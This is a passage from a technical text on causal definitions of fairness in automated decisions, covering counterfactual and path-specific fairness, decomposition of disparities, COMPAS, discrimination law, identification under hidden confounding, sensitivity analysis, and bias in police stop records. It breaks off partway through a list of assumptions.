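Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require a prediction to be the same for a person as it would have been had that person belonged to another group. For someone with attribute x and other features w, and for every other group x′ and every prediction y,

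P(Ŷx(U) = y | X = x, W = w) = P(Ŷx′(U) = y | X = x, W = w)

Under this definition, only the background factors U stay fixed. Everything that X affects changes with X, so comparing two identical applications under different names does not test the definition. It belongs to the third level, counterfactuals, and calculating it takes three steps.

Suppose a law school uses an entrance test on which members of group 1 score 10 points more than members of group 0 because they went to better schools. An applicant's score is W = 60 + 10X + U, where X is the applicant's group (0 or 1) and U covers everything else about the applicant. One applicant from group 0 scores 68.

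1. **Abduction.** Infer the background factors from what is known. Since 68 = 60 + U, her U is 8.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X with X = 1.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the model again. Her score would have been 60 + 10 + 8 = 78.

If the school admits people who score at least 70, it rejects her but would have admitted her if she had been in group 1, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. A rule that admits everyone with U of at least 5 is counterfactually fair and would admit her in either group. This rule amounts to a pass mark of 65 for group 0 and 75 for group 1. Any prediction based only on variables that X doesn't affect is counterfactually fair.

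Leaving X out of a model can therefore make it less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that group. A linear model that also uses the driver's race can separate a preference for red cars from aggressive driving, and it is counterfactually fair.

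Kusner and colleagues also predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex could have affected every recorded score, so no recorded feature was safe to use directly. One of their models inferred a hidden variable called "knowledge", and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. Their root-mean-square errors were 0.929 and 0.918 respectively, compared with 0.873 for a model with all the data and 0.894 for one without race and sex. The loss of accuracy is small, and it's hard to say how much of it is a real drawback, because race and sex may also have affected the grades the models were predicting.

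Plečko and Bareinboim object that the definition considers only the total effect on each person. They imagine a firm where women do their jobs better than men, and where an executive's bias adds just enough to men's salaries to cancel the difference. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair, although the firm underpays women for their work. The opposite problem occurs at Berkeley, where admissions violate counterfactual fairness even if committees ignore sex. Some rejected women would have been admitted had they been men, because they would have chosen another department.

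Plečko and Bareinboim also object to how the definition handles spurious effects, because it permits any use of variables that X does not affect, including a neighbourhood that the applicant's grandparents could not leave. Kusner and colleagues answer that the mother's race should also be a protected attribute if it influences the child's. This would account for some inherited disadvantage, but few datasets record the ancestors of X.

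### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

The law school's counterfactually fair rule admits the same share of each group, because U has the same distribution in both. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue more generally that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. In their experiments, two simple methods that keep the ranking within each group outperformed three published algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

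The first half of the claim holds if nothing confounds X, and Bhadane and colleagues prove it for the Berkeley graph. It fails when X is confounded, as Silva (2024) explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Race doesn't affect a defendant's age, so a risk score based only on age is counterfactually fair, but a group that is younger on average will get higher scores.

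Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, also gives a counterexample to the second half, which can be adapted to the law school. Suppose each applicant has one background factor as a member of group 0 and another as a member of group 1. Each factor follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the two have correlation ρ. The pass marks of 65 and 75 admit 31% of each group whatever ρ is, so demographic parity holds. The applicant who scored 68 passes as a member of group 0, but her chance of passing as a member of group 1 depends on ρ.

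| Correlation ρ | Her chance of passing as a member of group 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0 | 31% |
| −1 | 0% |

The rule is counterfactually fair only in the first row. As with the two versions of the Berkeley model, no data or experiment can show which row is true, so equal admission rates can't prove that the rule is counterfactually fair.

Silva is right on the logic, but Rosenblatt and Witter still have a practical point. Analysts often assume that ρ is 1, as in the law-school model with leftover scores. Under that assumption, and without confounders, a rule that equalises admission rates and keeps the ranking within each group gives each person the same decision as a counterfactually fair rule would. The counterfactual definition then adds only an interpretation that nobody can test.

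### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness allows no causal path from X, which is why it condemns neutral committees at Berkeley. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser instead defined discrimination as an effect of X along paths that the analyst considers unfair. They proposed fitting models under a limit on the average size of that effect. Silvia Chiappa's work in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies the idea to individuals. If π is the set of disallowed paths, the definition requires

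P(ŷ with x′ along π and x along all other paths | x, w) = P(ŷ with x along all paths | x, w)

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute the left-hand side by going through the model twice. Suppose the law school adds an interview rating, W₂ = 4 + 2X + U₂, to the test score W₁, and ranks applicants by W₁ + 5W₂. The school considers the influence of group acceptable on the test score but not on the interview rating. The applicant has a test score of 68 and a rating of 5, for a total of 93.

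The first pass sets X to 0 and reproduces these values. The second sets X to 1 but carries the change only along disallowed paths, so her rating rises to 7, her test score stays at 68, and her total rises from 93 to 103. This 10-point difference violates path-specific fairness. Counterfactual fairness would compare 93 with 113, because it also changes the test score. The school could correct the unfairness by using 7 as her rating and leaving her test score unchanged.

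Now suppose that interviewers see the test score, and that the school allows the path X → W₁ → Ŷ but not X → W₁ → W₂ → Ŷ. The calculation must then use a test score of 68 on one path and 78 on the other for the same applicant. Someone who knows the equations can still do the calculation, but the graph and ordinary data generally don't determine the answer. *PC-Fairness* (2019) calculates upper and lower bounds for such cases. Its general definition also covers several other definitions of fairness, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) shows. For example, it becomes counterfactual fairness if all causal paths are disallowed and the analyst conditions on everything recorded about a person.

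### Splitting the raw gap

The definitions so far are conditions that a predictor meets or fails. In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed measures that divide an observed gap among its sources. In the notation used earlier for natural effects, the raw gap is the sum of three parts:

**Direct:** P(Y(x1, W(x0)) = y | x0) − P(y | x0)

**Indirect:** P(Y(x1) = y | x0) − P(Y(x1, W(x0)) = y | x0)

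**Spurious:** P(y | x1) − P(Y(x1) = y | x0)

The calculation begins with the actual members of group 0. The direct part is the change in their outcomes if the decision-maker treated them as members of group 1 but their mediators stayed the same. The indirect part is the further change if their mediators also became what they would have been in group 1. The spurious part is the remaining change when the actual members of group 1 replace them. The first two parts resemble natural effects, except that they average over group 0 instead of the whole population.

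These are third-level quantities, but they are averages and can be calculated from ordinary data under the standard fairness model. The spurious part, for instance, is Σz P(y | x1, z) [P(z | x1) − P(z | x0)].

The table applies each definition to Berkeley, on the assumption that sex affects the choice of department and committees certainly ignore sex.

| Definition | What must not change the prediction | Level | Berkeley |
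|---|---|---|---|
| No unresolved discrimination | X, along any path without a resolving variable | graph only | passes if department is resolving |
| No proxy discrimination | setting the proxy | intervention | passes unless department is a proxy |
| Justifiable fairness | setting X, with at least the admissible variables fixed | intervention | passes if department is admissible |
| Counterfactual fairness | a different X for the same person, along all paths | counterfactual | fails |
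| Path-specific fairness | a different X for the same person, along disallowed paths | counterfactual | passes if the path through department is allowed |
| Split of the raw gap | (measures each part, sets no condition) | counterfactual | direct 0, indirect 14 points, spurious 0 |

Four of the six verdicts depend on how the analyst classifies department, and nothing in the data can settle that.

### What the split shows about COMPAS

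Plečko and Bareinboim also split the 9-point raw gap between non-white and white defendants in the COMPAS data, treating age and sex as confounders (Z) and the criminal record and current charge as mediators (W). They estimate the indirect part at 5.3 ± 0.4 points and the spurious part at 4.3 ± 0.9. Subtracting both from the raw gap leaves a direct part of about −0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) attributes about 85% of the spurious effect to age and the rest to sex.

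Plečko and Bareinboim describe the 9 points as a gap in high-risk classifications, but the figure matches the gap in recorded reoffending in the counts that ProPublica published. About 48% of non-white and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years, whereas the tool rated 52% and 35% as medium or high risk, a gap of 17 points. The split therefore seems to describe recorded reoffending, which also depends on whom the police catch. If so, a direct part near zero would be weak evidence about the tool.

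*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) analyses COMPAS's predictions separately and finds that race affects them both directly and indirectly. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, so the apparent direct effect probably runs through answers that the public data omit, such as those about family and neighbourhood. If those answers were recorded as mediators, some or all of the apparent direct effect would become indirect.

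Removing an effect from a prediction can make it less accurate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measured this for models trained on the COMPAS data, using a standard score for how well a model ranks people by risk. Removing the indirect effect lowered that score by about 12%, removing the spurious effect lowered it by about 6%, and removing the direct effect barely changed it. A court that forbids only the direct use of race would therefore reduce accuracy very little. Accuracy would fall more if the court also required removing the effects that involve criminal records and age.

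### The Fair Prediction Theorem

Many methods for training fair models require a raw gap of zero, which can make a model's predictions depend directly on group membership when they didn't before. In the law school example, suppose first-year marks equal half the test score W plus noise, so group membership X has no direct effect on them. The most accurate prediction is 0.5W, which gives group 1 an average advantage of 5 points, all of it indirect. If the school requires a raw gap of zero, the most accurate linear prediction becomes 0.5W − 5X, which keeps the indirect effect of +5 points and adds a direct effect of −5 points to cancel it.

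Plečko and Bareinboim's Fair Prediction Theorem generalises this. It applies to linear models that fit the standard fairness model, with coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1. In each model, the most accurate linear predictor with a raw gap of zero has direct, indirect and spurious parts that cancel out. The probability that all three parts are zero is zero, because the constraint fixes only their sum.

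By the theorem, there is also a tolerance such that at most a quarter of the random models keep all three parts within it. This tolerance depends on the number of variables and could be small, so the remaining parts may be small too. Plečko and Bareinboim also tried three standard methods on the COMPAS data. The methods all substantially reduced the raw gap but did not necessarily remove the separate parts.

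Their remedy is to constrain each part separately and exempt any that are allowed. In the law school example, X has no direct effect on a linear prediction only if the prediction leaves out X, and no indirect effect only if it leaves out the test. Under both constraints, the school would have to predict the same mark for everyone. By contrast, 0.5W − 5X still uses the information in the test, and it is counterfactually fair if each applicant's U would be the same in either group. Someone who cares about the total effect on each applicant will prefer this prediction, while someone who objects to any direct use of group membership will reject it.

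### What can be known about a deployed model

Researchers who study human decisions have to infer how the decision-maker responded to each characteristic. When a model makes the decision, the last step is a known function, Ŷ = f(x, z, w). An auditor with access can change only x in a defendant's file and rerun the model to get the exact direct effect for that file. If x is not an input, the direct effect is zero by construction, provided the auditor has all the inputs.

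A hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the true outcome Y is also less of a problem here, because the model does not take it as an input. Plečko and Bareinboim's method of constraining each part still works when hidden variables link Y to X, Z or W.

The uncertainty is in how the inputs got their values. An auditor can enter 78 instead of 68 into the law school's formula and see the result. But the claim that this applicant would have scored 78 rests on an assumed model of how schooling affects test scores, and access to the school's software can't confirm it. An outsider may not even have that access, since companies often keep their models secret, as the makers of COMPAS did.

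### From paths to legal doctrines

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the three parts of the gap to American law. Disparate treatment, which forbids treating people differently because of race or sex, corresponds to the direct part. Disparate impact corresponds to the indirect and spurious parts. Business necessity, the defence that a practice is needed for the job, determines which variables are exempt. Their procedure first tests whether the direct part is zero. It then tests the indirect part, unless W is exempt, and the spurious part, unless Z is exempt.

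Matching disparate treatment to direct effects is a useful way to organise evidence, but the match is loose. Disparate treatment usually depends on intent. An employer who adopts a diploma requirement to exclude one group is liable for disparate treatment, even though the effect runs through a mediator, the diploma. An apparent direct effect may also be an indirect effect through a mediator that the analysis left out.

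Fairness corrections can be unlawful. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. An employer therefore couldn't lawfully adopt the law school's counterfactually fair pass marks of 65 and 75, or a prediction that subtracts 5 points from one group's test results.

Someone also has to decide which paths are allowed. In Salimi and colleagues' system, the user decides, and the user may be the employer whose practices are in question. Under Title VII, a court decides. If the plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally useful practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

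Research papers contain hypothetical examples of such rulings, which differ even for the same data. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, a court hearing a case about COMPAS exempts only the spurious effect. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the court exempts both the spurious and the indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim's judge accepts age, prior offences and the degree of the charge but rejects sex and juvenile offences, so an analyst has to split both Z and W.

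*Mind the Gap* also shows that allowing a causal path doesn't settle how much influence may pass along it. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% risk of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49% risk, entirely because of an allowed variable. A tool that labels people high-risk above 50% would label everyone in the first group and no one in the second, turning a 2-point gap into a 100-point gap. The paper finds that converting predictions into yes-or-no labels significantly increased the indirect and spurious effects in the COMPAS data. A court that allows a variable because it predicts reoffending hasn't necessarily approved this amplification.

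The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The order could not repeal the disparate impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue under those provisions, so the indirect and spurious parts of a gap remain relevant in their cases.

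European Union law similarly separates direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive, an employer or firm can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination has no such general defence.

The protection can also cover people whom a counterfactual test would miss. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had mounted meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, too high for customers to read. A non-Roma shopkeeper there complained, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive protected her too. Her meter would have been in the same place if her own ethnicity had been different, so her treatment satisfies counterfactual fairness. To represent her complaint, an analyst would have to treat the district's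 ethnic composition as the protected attribute.

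## When do hidden common causes make the answer impossible to compute?

An analyst who has chosen a definition of fairness and decided which paths to allow still has to calculate the quantity in the definition. This may be impossible, even with a correct causal graph and unlimited data, because some variables were not recorded.

### When nothing is hidden

If the data include every common cause, the analyst can calculate the effect of any intervention. For an intervention on a variable X, adjusting for the direct causes of X always works. They can't be effects of X, because the graph has no cycles. They also block every back-door path, because each such path reaches X through one of its direct causes. The arrow from that cause points to X, so the cause can't be a collider on the path.

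By the same reasoning, the distribution of all the other variables after an intervention on X is the product of P(v | direct causes of V) over every variable V except X, with X set to x. The intervention replaces only X's equation, and we can estimate from ordinary data how every other variable responds to its causes if the relevant combinations of values occur.

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of an automated system for firing teachers, which critics suspect of penalising those whose pupils start the year with low scores. X is the pupils' initial level, and the school's neighbourhood Z affects both X and the firing decision. Half of the classes are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start at a high level, compared with 20% in poor neighbourhoods.

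| | Fired, poor neighbourhood | Fired, rich neighbourhood | Fired overall | Fired, adjusted for neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level class | 2% | 6.75% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Low-level class | 1% | 25% | 5.8% | 13% |

The raw gap is zero, but giving every teacher a low-level class instead of a high-level one would raise the firing rate by 8.6 percentage points.

### The bow graph

Now suppose nobody recorded the neighbourhood. The graph then has X → Y and a hidden common cause of both, as in the earlier illustration of identification. Researchers call it the bow graph, after its shape.

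The data now show only that half of the classes start at each level and that the system fires 5.8% of the teachers in each half. These data fit the original model, in which a low-level class raises the chance of being fired by 8.6 percentage points. They fit equally well a model in which the system fires 5.8% of teachers at random, so the effect is zero. They also fit a third model, made by swapping the labels "high" and "low" in the original, in which a low-level class lowers that chance. We therefore can't tell from the data even the direction of the effect.

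Bows are a more serious problem when X is race than when it is sex, because many datasets lack the data on family wealth or region needed to block the path through family history.

### Which hidden causes matter

To calculate the effect of X on Y, an analyst has to separate how other variables respond to X from how X got its own value. A hidden common cause sometimes mixes the two. Jin Tian and Pearl published a convenient test for this in 2002. The analyst first removes every variable that doesn't lead to Y, then looks for a chain of double-headed arrows from X to any variable that X directly affects. If there is no such chain, the data determine the effect.

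The standard fairness model passes this test, because its double-headed arrow joins X to the confounders Z, which X does not affect. The model still passes if a hidden variable affects both the mediators W and the outcome Y, since that link doesn't reach X. It fails if a hidden variable affects both X and W.

A graph that fails this test may still allow the calculation. Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2006 that the data cannot determine the effect of X on Y if and only if the graph contains a structure they called a hedge. A hedge consists of a set of variables that includes X and a smaller set within it that does not. In each set, hidden common causes link all the variables, directly or in a chain. The arrows inside both sets lead to the same end points, which are Y or causes of Y. In the bow graph, the two sets are {X, Y} and {Y}. Any graph with a hedge allows two models, like those for the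 teachers, with the same data but different effects.

### The front-door route

Sometimes a recorded mediator makes up for an unrecorded confounder. Pearl's front-door criterion has three conditions:

1. X affects Y only through W.
2. No back-door path between X and W is open.
3. X blocks every back-door path between W and Y.

Suppose a border agency's software flags some travellers partly by their names, and officers then decide whom to refuse. Officers respond to the flag and to a traveller's home region, which nobody recorded. Family history affects both a traveller's home region and their group. Assume that group affects refusals only through the flag, and that the two groups are equal in size.

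| | Flagged | Refused if flagged | Refused if not flagged | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| Group 0 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% |

The raw gap is 18 points. Nothing confounds group and flag, so belonging to group 1 raises the chance of a flag by 40 points. The flag and the refusal are linked by the back-door path W ← X ← U → Y, where U is family history, and adjusting for group blocks it. A flag raises the chance of refusal by 20 points in either group. The effect of group is therefore 40% of 20 points, or 8 points, and the other 10 points are spurious. The general formula is:

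P(y | do(x)) = Σw P(w | x) Σx′ P(y | x′, w) P(x′)

It gives refusal rates of 37% and 29%.

The front-door criterion is of limited use in discrimination cases because its first condition excludes the direct effect that a plaintiff like Carson alleges. If the officers also penalised group 1 directly by a fixed number of points, the formula would still give 8 points, and the analyst would mistake the penalty for part of the spurious gap. The calculation can show what the software contributes, but not that the officers imposed no direct penalty.

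In this formula, the flag responds to the value x that the analyst sets for X, while the refusal rate is averaged over the values x′ that people actually have. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, show that formulas of this kind arise both in front-door models and in mediation analysis, where the analyst also gives X different values along different arrows.

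### Why natural effects need more than total effects

If W and Y have a hidden common cause, the analyst can still compute the total effect but cannot split it into direct and indirect parts, as in the earlier hiring example with the degree.

Natural effects also require an assumption that even experiments on X and W can't test. For example, in an invented college, half the applicants are suited to sciences and half to arts. Applicants would choose the department that suits them if they were women, and would toss a coin if they were men. Committees toss a coin for applicants they treat as women, and admit those they treat as men only if the department suits them.

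If an experimenter set everyone's sex, department, or both, the college would admit half of the applicants every time. But if applicants chose departments as women and committees treated them as men, every applicant would be in a suitable department and would get in. The natural direct effect of being a man is therefore +50 percentage points. At a second college, where committees decide every application by tossing a coin, all these experiments would give the same results, but the natural direct effect would be zero.

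Pearl's mediation formula gives zero for both colleges. That answer is wrong for the first college because aptitude is a hidden common cause of department and admission, and none of the experiments above would reveal the error.

A different experiment would distinguish the two colleges. Someone could leave women's applications unchanged but tell the committees that they came from men. The first college would then admit all of these applicants and the second would admit half. This is one advantage of experiments on perceived sex or race, in which the mediators already have their values when the experimenter changes what the decision-maker sees.

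### The recanting witness

Path-specific effects can be impossible to calculate even when no variables are hidden. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that this happens when an allowed path and a disallowed path run together from X to some variable and then separate on the way to Y. They called that variable a recanting witness because the calculation requires it to have one value on the first path and a different value on the second.

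The law school that allows group to influence test scores but not interview ratings has this problem if interviewers see the scores. In a simplified version, 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 pass the test. Interviewers approve 80% of those who passed and 30% of those who failed. The school admits people who pass and are approved by the interviewers, so it admits 40% of group 0.

To isolate the disallowed path, X → test → interview → admission, the analyst gives each person the test result that person would have in group 0, but has the interviewers react to the result the same person would have in group 1. The answer depends on how many people would pass the test in both groups.

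| How the two test results are related | Would pass in both groups | Admitted | Effect along the disallowed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would pass in group 0 would also pass in group 1 | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| The two results are independent | 35% | 32.5% | −7.5 points |
| As few people as possible would pass in both | 20% | 25% | −15 points |

No one takes the test as a member of both groups, so data can't show which row is true. The difficulty disappears if the school allows both paths through the test or neither. It also disappears for average effects in a linear model without interactions, because the two paths' contributions add up.

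### Individual counterfactuals and the causal hierarchy theorem

A claim about one person can remain undetermined even in a simpler graph, with a single arrow X → Y and no hidden common cause, as in the coin-toss admissions described earlier. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the survival rate is 50% with or without a treatment. If the treatment does nothing, a patient who received it and died would have died anyway. But if it saves half of the patients and kills the other half, this patient would have survived without it. Both cases would give the same results in any experiment. They also have the same graph, because a graph shows what may affect Y but doesn't limit how the causes combine.

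The causal hierarchy theorem generalises these examples to all three of Pearl's levels. It states that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level don't determine all the answers at the next without further assumptions. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. If the variables are associated, a model in which one hidden variable drives all of them, and none affects another, can always reproduce the data. They prove separately that the effects of interventions determine all counterfactuals only in rare cases. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, experiments show how every individual would respond.

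### Bounds without assumptions

Even when the data don't determine an effect, they may limit it. Consider two groups of equal size with outcome rates of 59% and 45%, the same rates as in the Berkeley model, and suppose that the hidden common causes of group and outcome could be of any kind. We want to know what would happen if everyone belonged to group 1. For half of the population we already know, because they do belong to it. The other half might all have the outcome or might all lack it. In general,

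P(X = x, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(X = x, Y = 0)

For group 1 the limits are 0.5 × 59% = 29.5% and 100% − 0.5 × 41% = 79.5%. For group 0 they are 22.5% and 72.5%. The total effect is lowest when group 1's rate is at its lower limit and group 0's is at its upper limit, which gives 29.5 − 72.5 = −43 points. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 79.5 − 22.5 = +57 points.

This range is always 100 points wide, regardless of the sample size or the two outcome rates. It always includes zero, so an analyst who assumes nothing about hidden causes can never show that an effect exists.

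Assumptions about direction narrow the range. One assumption is that hidden advantages favour group 1, so its members would do at least as well as group 0's members if everyone belonged to the same group. The raw gap then overstates the effect, and the upper limit falls from 57 to 14 points. A second assumption, that nobody would do worse as a member of group 1, raises the lower limit from −43 to 0. Together, the two assumptions leave a range of 0 to 14 points. However, the second rules out discrimination against group 1 in advance, so it doesn't help a study meant to look for such discrimination.

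Another approach is to assume that hidden confounding is possible for only a certain share of people. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives bounds under this assumption, without requiring anyone to know who those people are. Its formulas give these ranges for the two groups above.

| Share of people for whom hidden confounding is possible | Total effect in percentage points |
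|---|---|
| 0% | 14 |
| 5% | 9 to 20 |
| 10% | 2 to 26 |
| 20% | −13 to 43 |
| 100% | −43 to 57 |

The conclusion that belonging to group 1 raises the outcome rate fails once the share reaches about 12%.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Calculations like this are called sensitivity analyses. They date back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on whether a hidden factor could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) distinguishes methods that calculate the range of effects for a given strength of confounding from methods that calculate how strong the confounding must be to explain an effect away.

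Many of these methods measure a hidden factor's strength by a number Γ, which limits how much learning someone's hidden factor can change the odds that they belong to group 1. If Γ is 1, the odds don't change. If Γ is 2, they can at most double or halve.

A Γ of 1.34 is enough to overturn the verdict in the example with rates of 59% and 45%. Suppose a hidden trait completely determines the outcome, and 59% of group 1 and 45% of group 0 have it. Group membership then has no effect on the outcome. Among people without the trait, the odds of belonging to group 1 are 41 to 55 instead of even, which is a change by a factor of 1.34.

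This value of Γ understates the confounding involved, because Γ limits only the link between the hidden trait and the group, and the trait also has an extreme effect on the outcome. A trait that raised the chance of the outcome by 40 points would have to be 35 points more common in group 1 to account for the whole gap. Analysts can judge whether this is plausible by comparing it with the strongest confounders they have measured.

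### Sensitivity tests of fairness verdicts

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) tested predictors that are counterfactually fair if there are no hidden common causes. One predicted the first-year marks of American law students from the parts of their earlier grades and admission test scores that race did not explain. The researchers then assumed that a hidden cause gave those two unexplained parts a correlation of p. For each value of p, they refitted the causal model, worked out what each student's grades and score would have been if the student had belonged to another racial group, and measured the average squared change in the prediction.

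The fair predictor's unfairness rose quickly at small positive correlations, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. It never reached the level of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. A second test gave a similar result. It used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict their health from their satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, and allowed hidden confounding among all three. The fair predictor remained fairer than the ordinary ones at every level of confounding tested.

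There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, for the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they changed when a student's group changed, and the two measures aren't directly comparable. Second, the hidden links joined mediators to each other and did not involve race. In a purely linear model, such links would do no harm, because they leave the total effect of race on each mediator unchanged and the predictor removes exactly that effect. The fitted models could include curves and interactions, so some unfairness was possible, but the test left out hidden causes involving race, which are the most likely to matter.

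Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) addressed part of this problem in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*. They extended the standard fairness model to allow hidden common causes of X and the outcome, of X and the mediators, and of X and the confounders. They derived bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects for any given Γ, then trained a model to keep the worst-case effects under those bounds close to zero.

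On simulated data, where the true effects were known, the bounds contained them as long as Γ was large enough. At one level of confounding, the direct effect was 6 to 14 points for an ordinary model, 5 to 6 points for a model trained to be fair on the assumption that there were no hidden common causes, and 0 to 1 point for the robust model. But the robust model could be much less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. At the next level of confounding, the ordinary model scored 0.80 and the robust model scored 0.52.

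Schröder and colleagues also predicted sentences for drug offences from a survey of American prison inmates, treating citizenship and relatives' imprisonment as hidden. An ordinary model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the robust model, trained with Γ = 2, predicted similar sentences for both. The paper does not report how large Γ would have to be to overturn a finding of discrimination. Its three kinds of hidden cause also exclude a common cause of the mediators and the outcome, the kind Kruskal raised in his objection to the Berkeley study.

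Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, used similar methods to study different flaws in 14 benchmark datasets. They varied how often the recorded outcome was wrong, how many people were missing, and how strongly a firm's other policies, such as a lender's interest rates, affected the outcome. None of these flaws is a hidden common cause of group and outcome, although Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, cite the study as evidence about hidden confounding.

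The results still show how fragile fairness measurements can be. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on a standard dataset of incomes. If up to 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing, the model's true violation of equalized odds could be as large as mathematically possible. Demographic parity was more robust, as expected, because it doesn't use the outcome.

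That is a worst case, and further assumptions can greatly improve on it. In the COMPAS data, the records omit offences the police never discovered. Suppose every recorded offence is real and, within each group, the chance of an offence going unrecorded is unrelated to the tool's prediction. Then the share of reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates as low-risk is the same in the records as in reality, however many offences the police missed. If officers watch people with high scores more closely, the second assumption fails and the result no longer holds.

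*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit procedure that rules a system "NonCompliant" if its measured causal unfairness exceeds 0.05. The researchers tested one such ruling by raising the strength of hidden confounding in steps from 0 to 1.5. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval never fell below about 0.21, so the ruling held at every value they tried. They describe this as robustness to "modest" confounding, but the test doesn't show how much confounding would overturn the ruling.

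## What if the data cover only people already stopped, arrested or hired?

When the data include only people selected by an earlier decision, hidden causes can distort a comparison between racial groups even if those causes have no connection with race. Police forces keep records of the people their officers stop, but rarely of those they see and leave alone. Employers know how well their staff perform, but not how well rejected applicants would have performed. If race influenced the earlier decision, analysing these records means conditioning on an effect of race.

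### How stop records can hide discrimination

Suppose an encounter is any occasion when an officer sees a civilian. X is the civilian's race, S is whether the officer stops the civilian, and Y is whether the officer uses force. U is a factor missing from the records, such as how serious the situation is. The graph has the arrows X → S, X → Y, S → Y, U → S and U → Y. S is a mediator on X → S → Y and a collider on X → S ← U → Y. The analyst has data only on stops, and X and U become dependent among stops even if they are independent among all encounters.

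In an invented city, officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians, and 100 encounters in each group are serious. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters, but in the minor ones they stop 10% of white people and 50% of Black people. They use force against white people in 40% of serious stops and 4% of minor stops. The rates for Black people are 4 percentage points higher, at 44% and 8%.

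| | White civilians | Black civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Force in serious stops | 40 of 100 (40%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Force in minor stops | 3.6 of 90 (4%) | 36 of 450 (8%) |
| Force in all stops | 43.6 of 190 (22.9%) | 80 of 550 (14.5%) |
| Force in all encounters | 43.6 of 1,000 (4.4%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |

Being Black raises the risk of force in both minor and serious stops, and nearly doubles it per encounter. Yet in the stop records alone, the rate of force is 8.4 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people. This is because officers stop so many Black people for minor matters that serious encounters make up only 18% of Black stops, compared with 53% of white stops. If officers discriminated more in deciding whom to stop for minor matters, the force figures would look even more favourable to Black people.

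### Correcting for the missing encounters

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argued in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that many studies of police discrimination have this flaw. Their main example was a 2019 study of New York by the economist Roland Fryer, who compared the use of force across recorded stops while controlling for many features of the civilian and the situation. Fryer had written that regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as randomly assigned given the controls. Race is as good as random in the invented city, since both groups have the same mix of encounters, but comparing recorded stops still gives an effect with the wrong sign.

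Knox and colleagues sort encounters by whether the officer would stop a civilian of each race. In an always-stop, the officer would stop a civilian of any race, while in a racial stop, the officer would stop a minority civilian but not a white one. If every white person stopped in the invented city would also have been stopped had they been Black, all 190 white stops are always-stops. The 550 Black stops then consist of 190 always-stops and 360 racial stops, so the share of racial stops among recorded minority stops, written ρ, is 65%.

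Their correction relies on four assumptions:

1. Officers record every stop and use no force without one.
2. Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
3. For civilians of the same race, force is at least as likely in always-stops as in racial stops.
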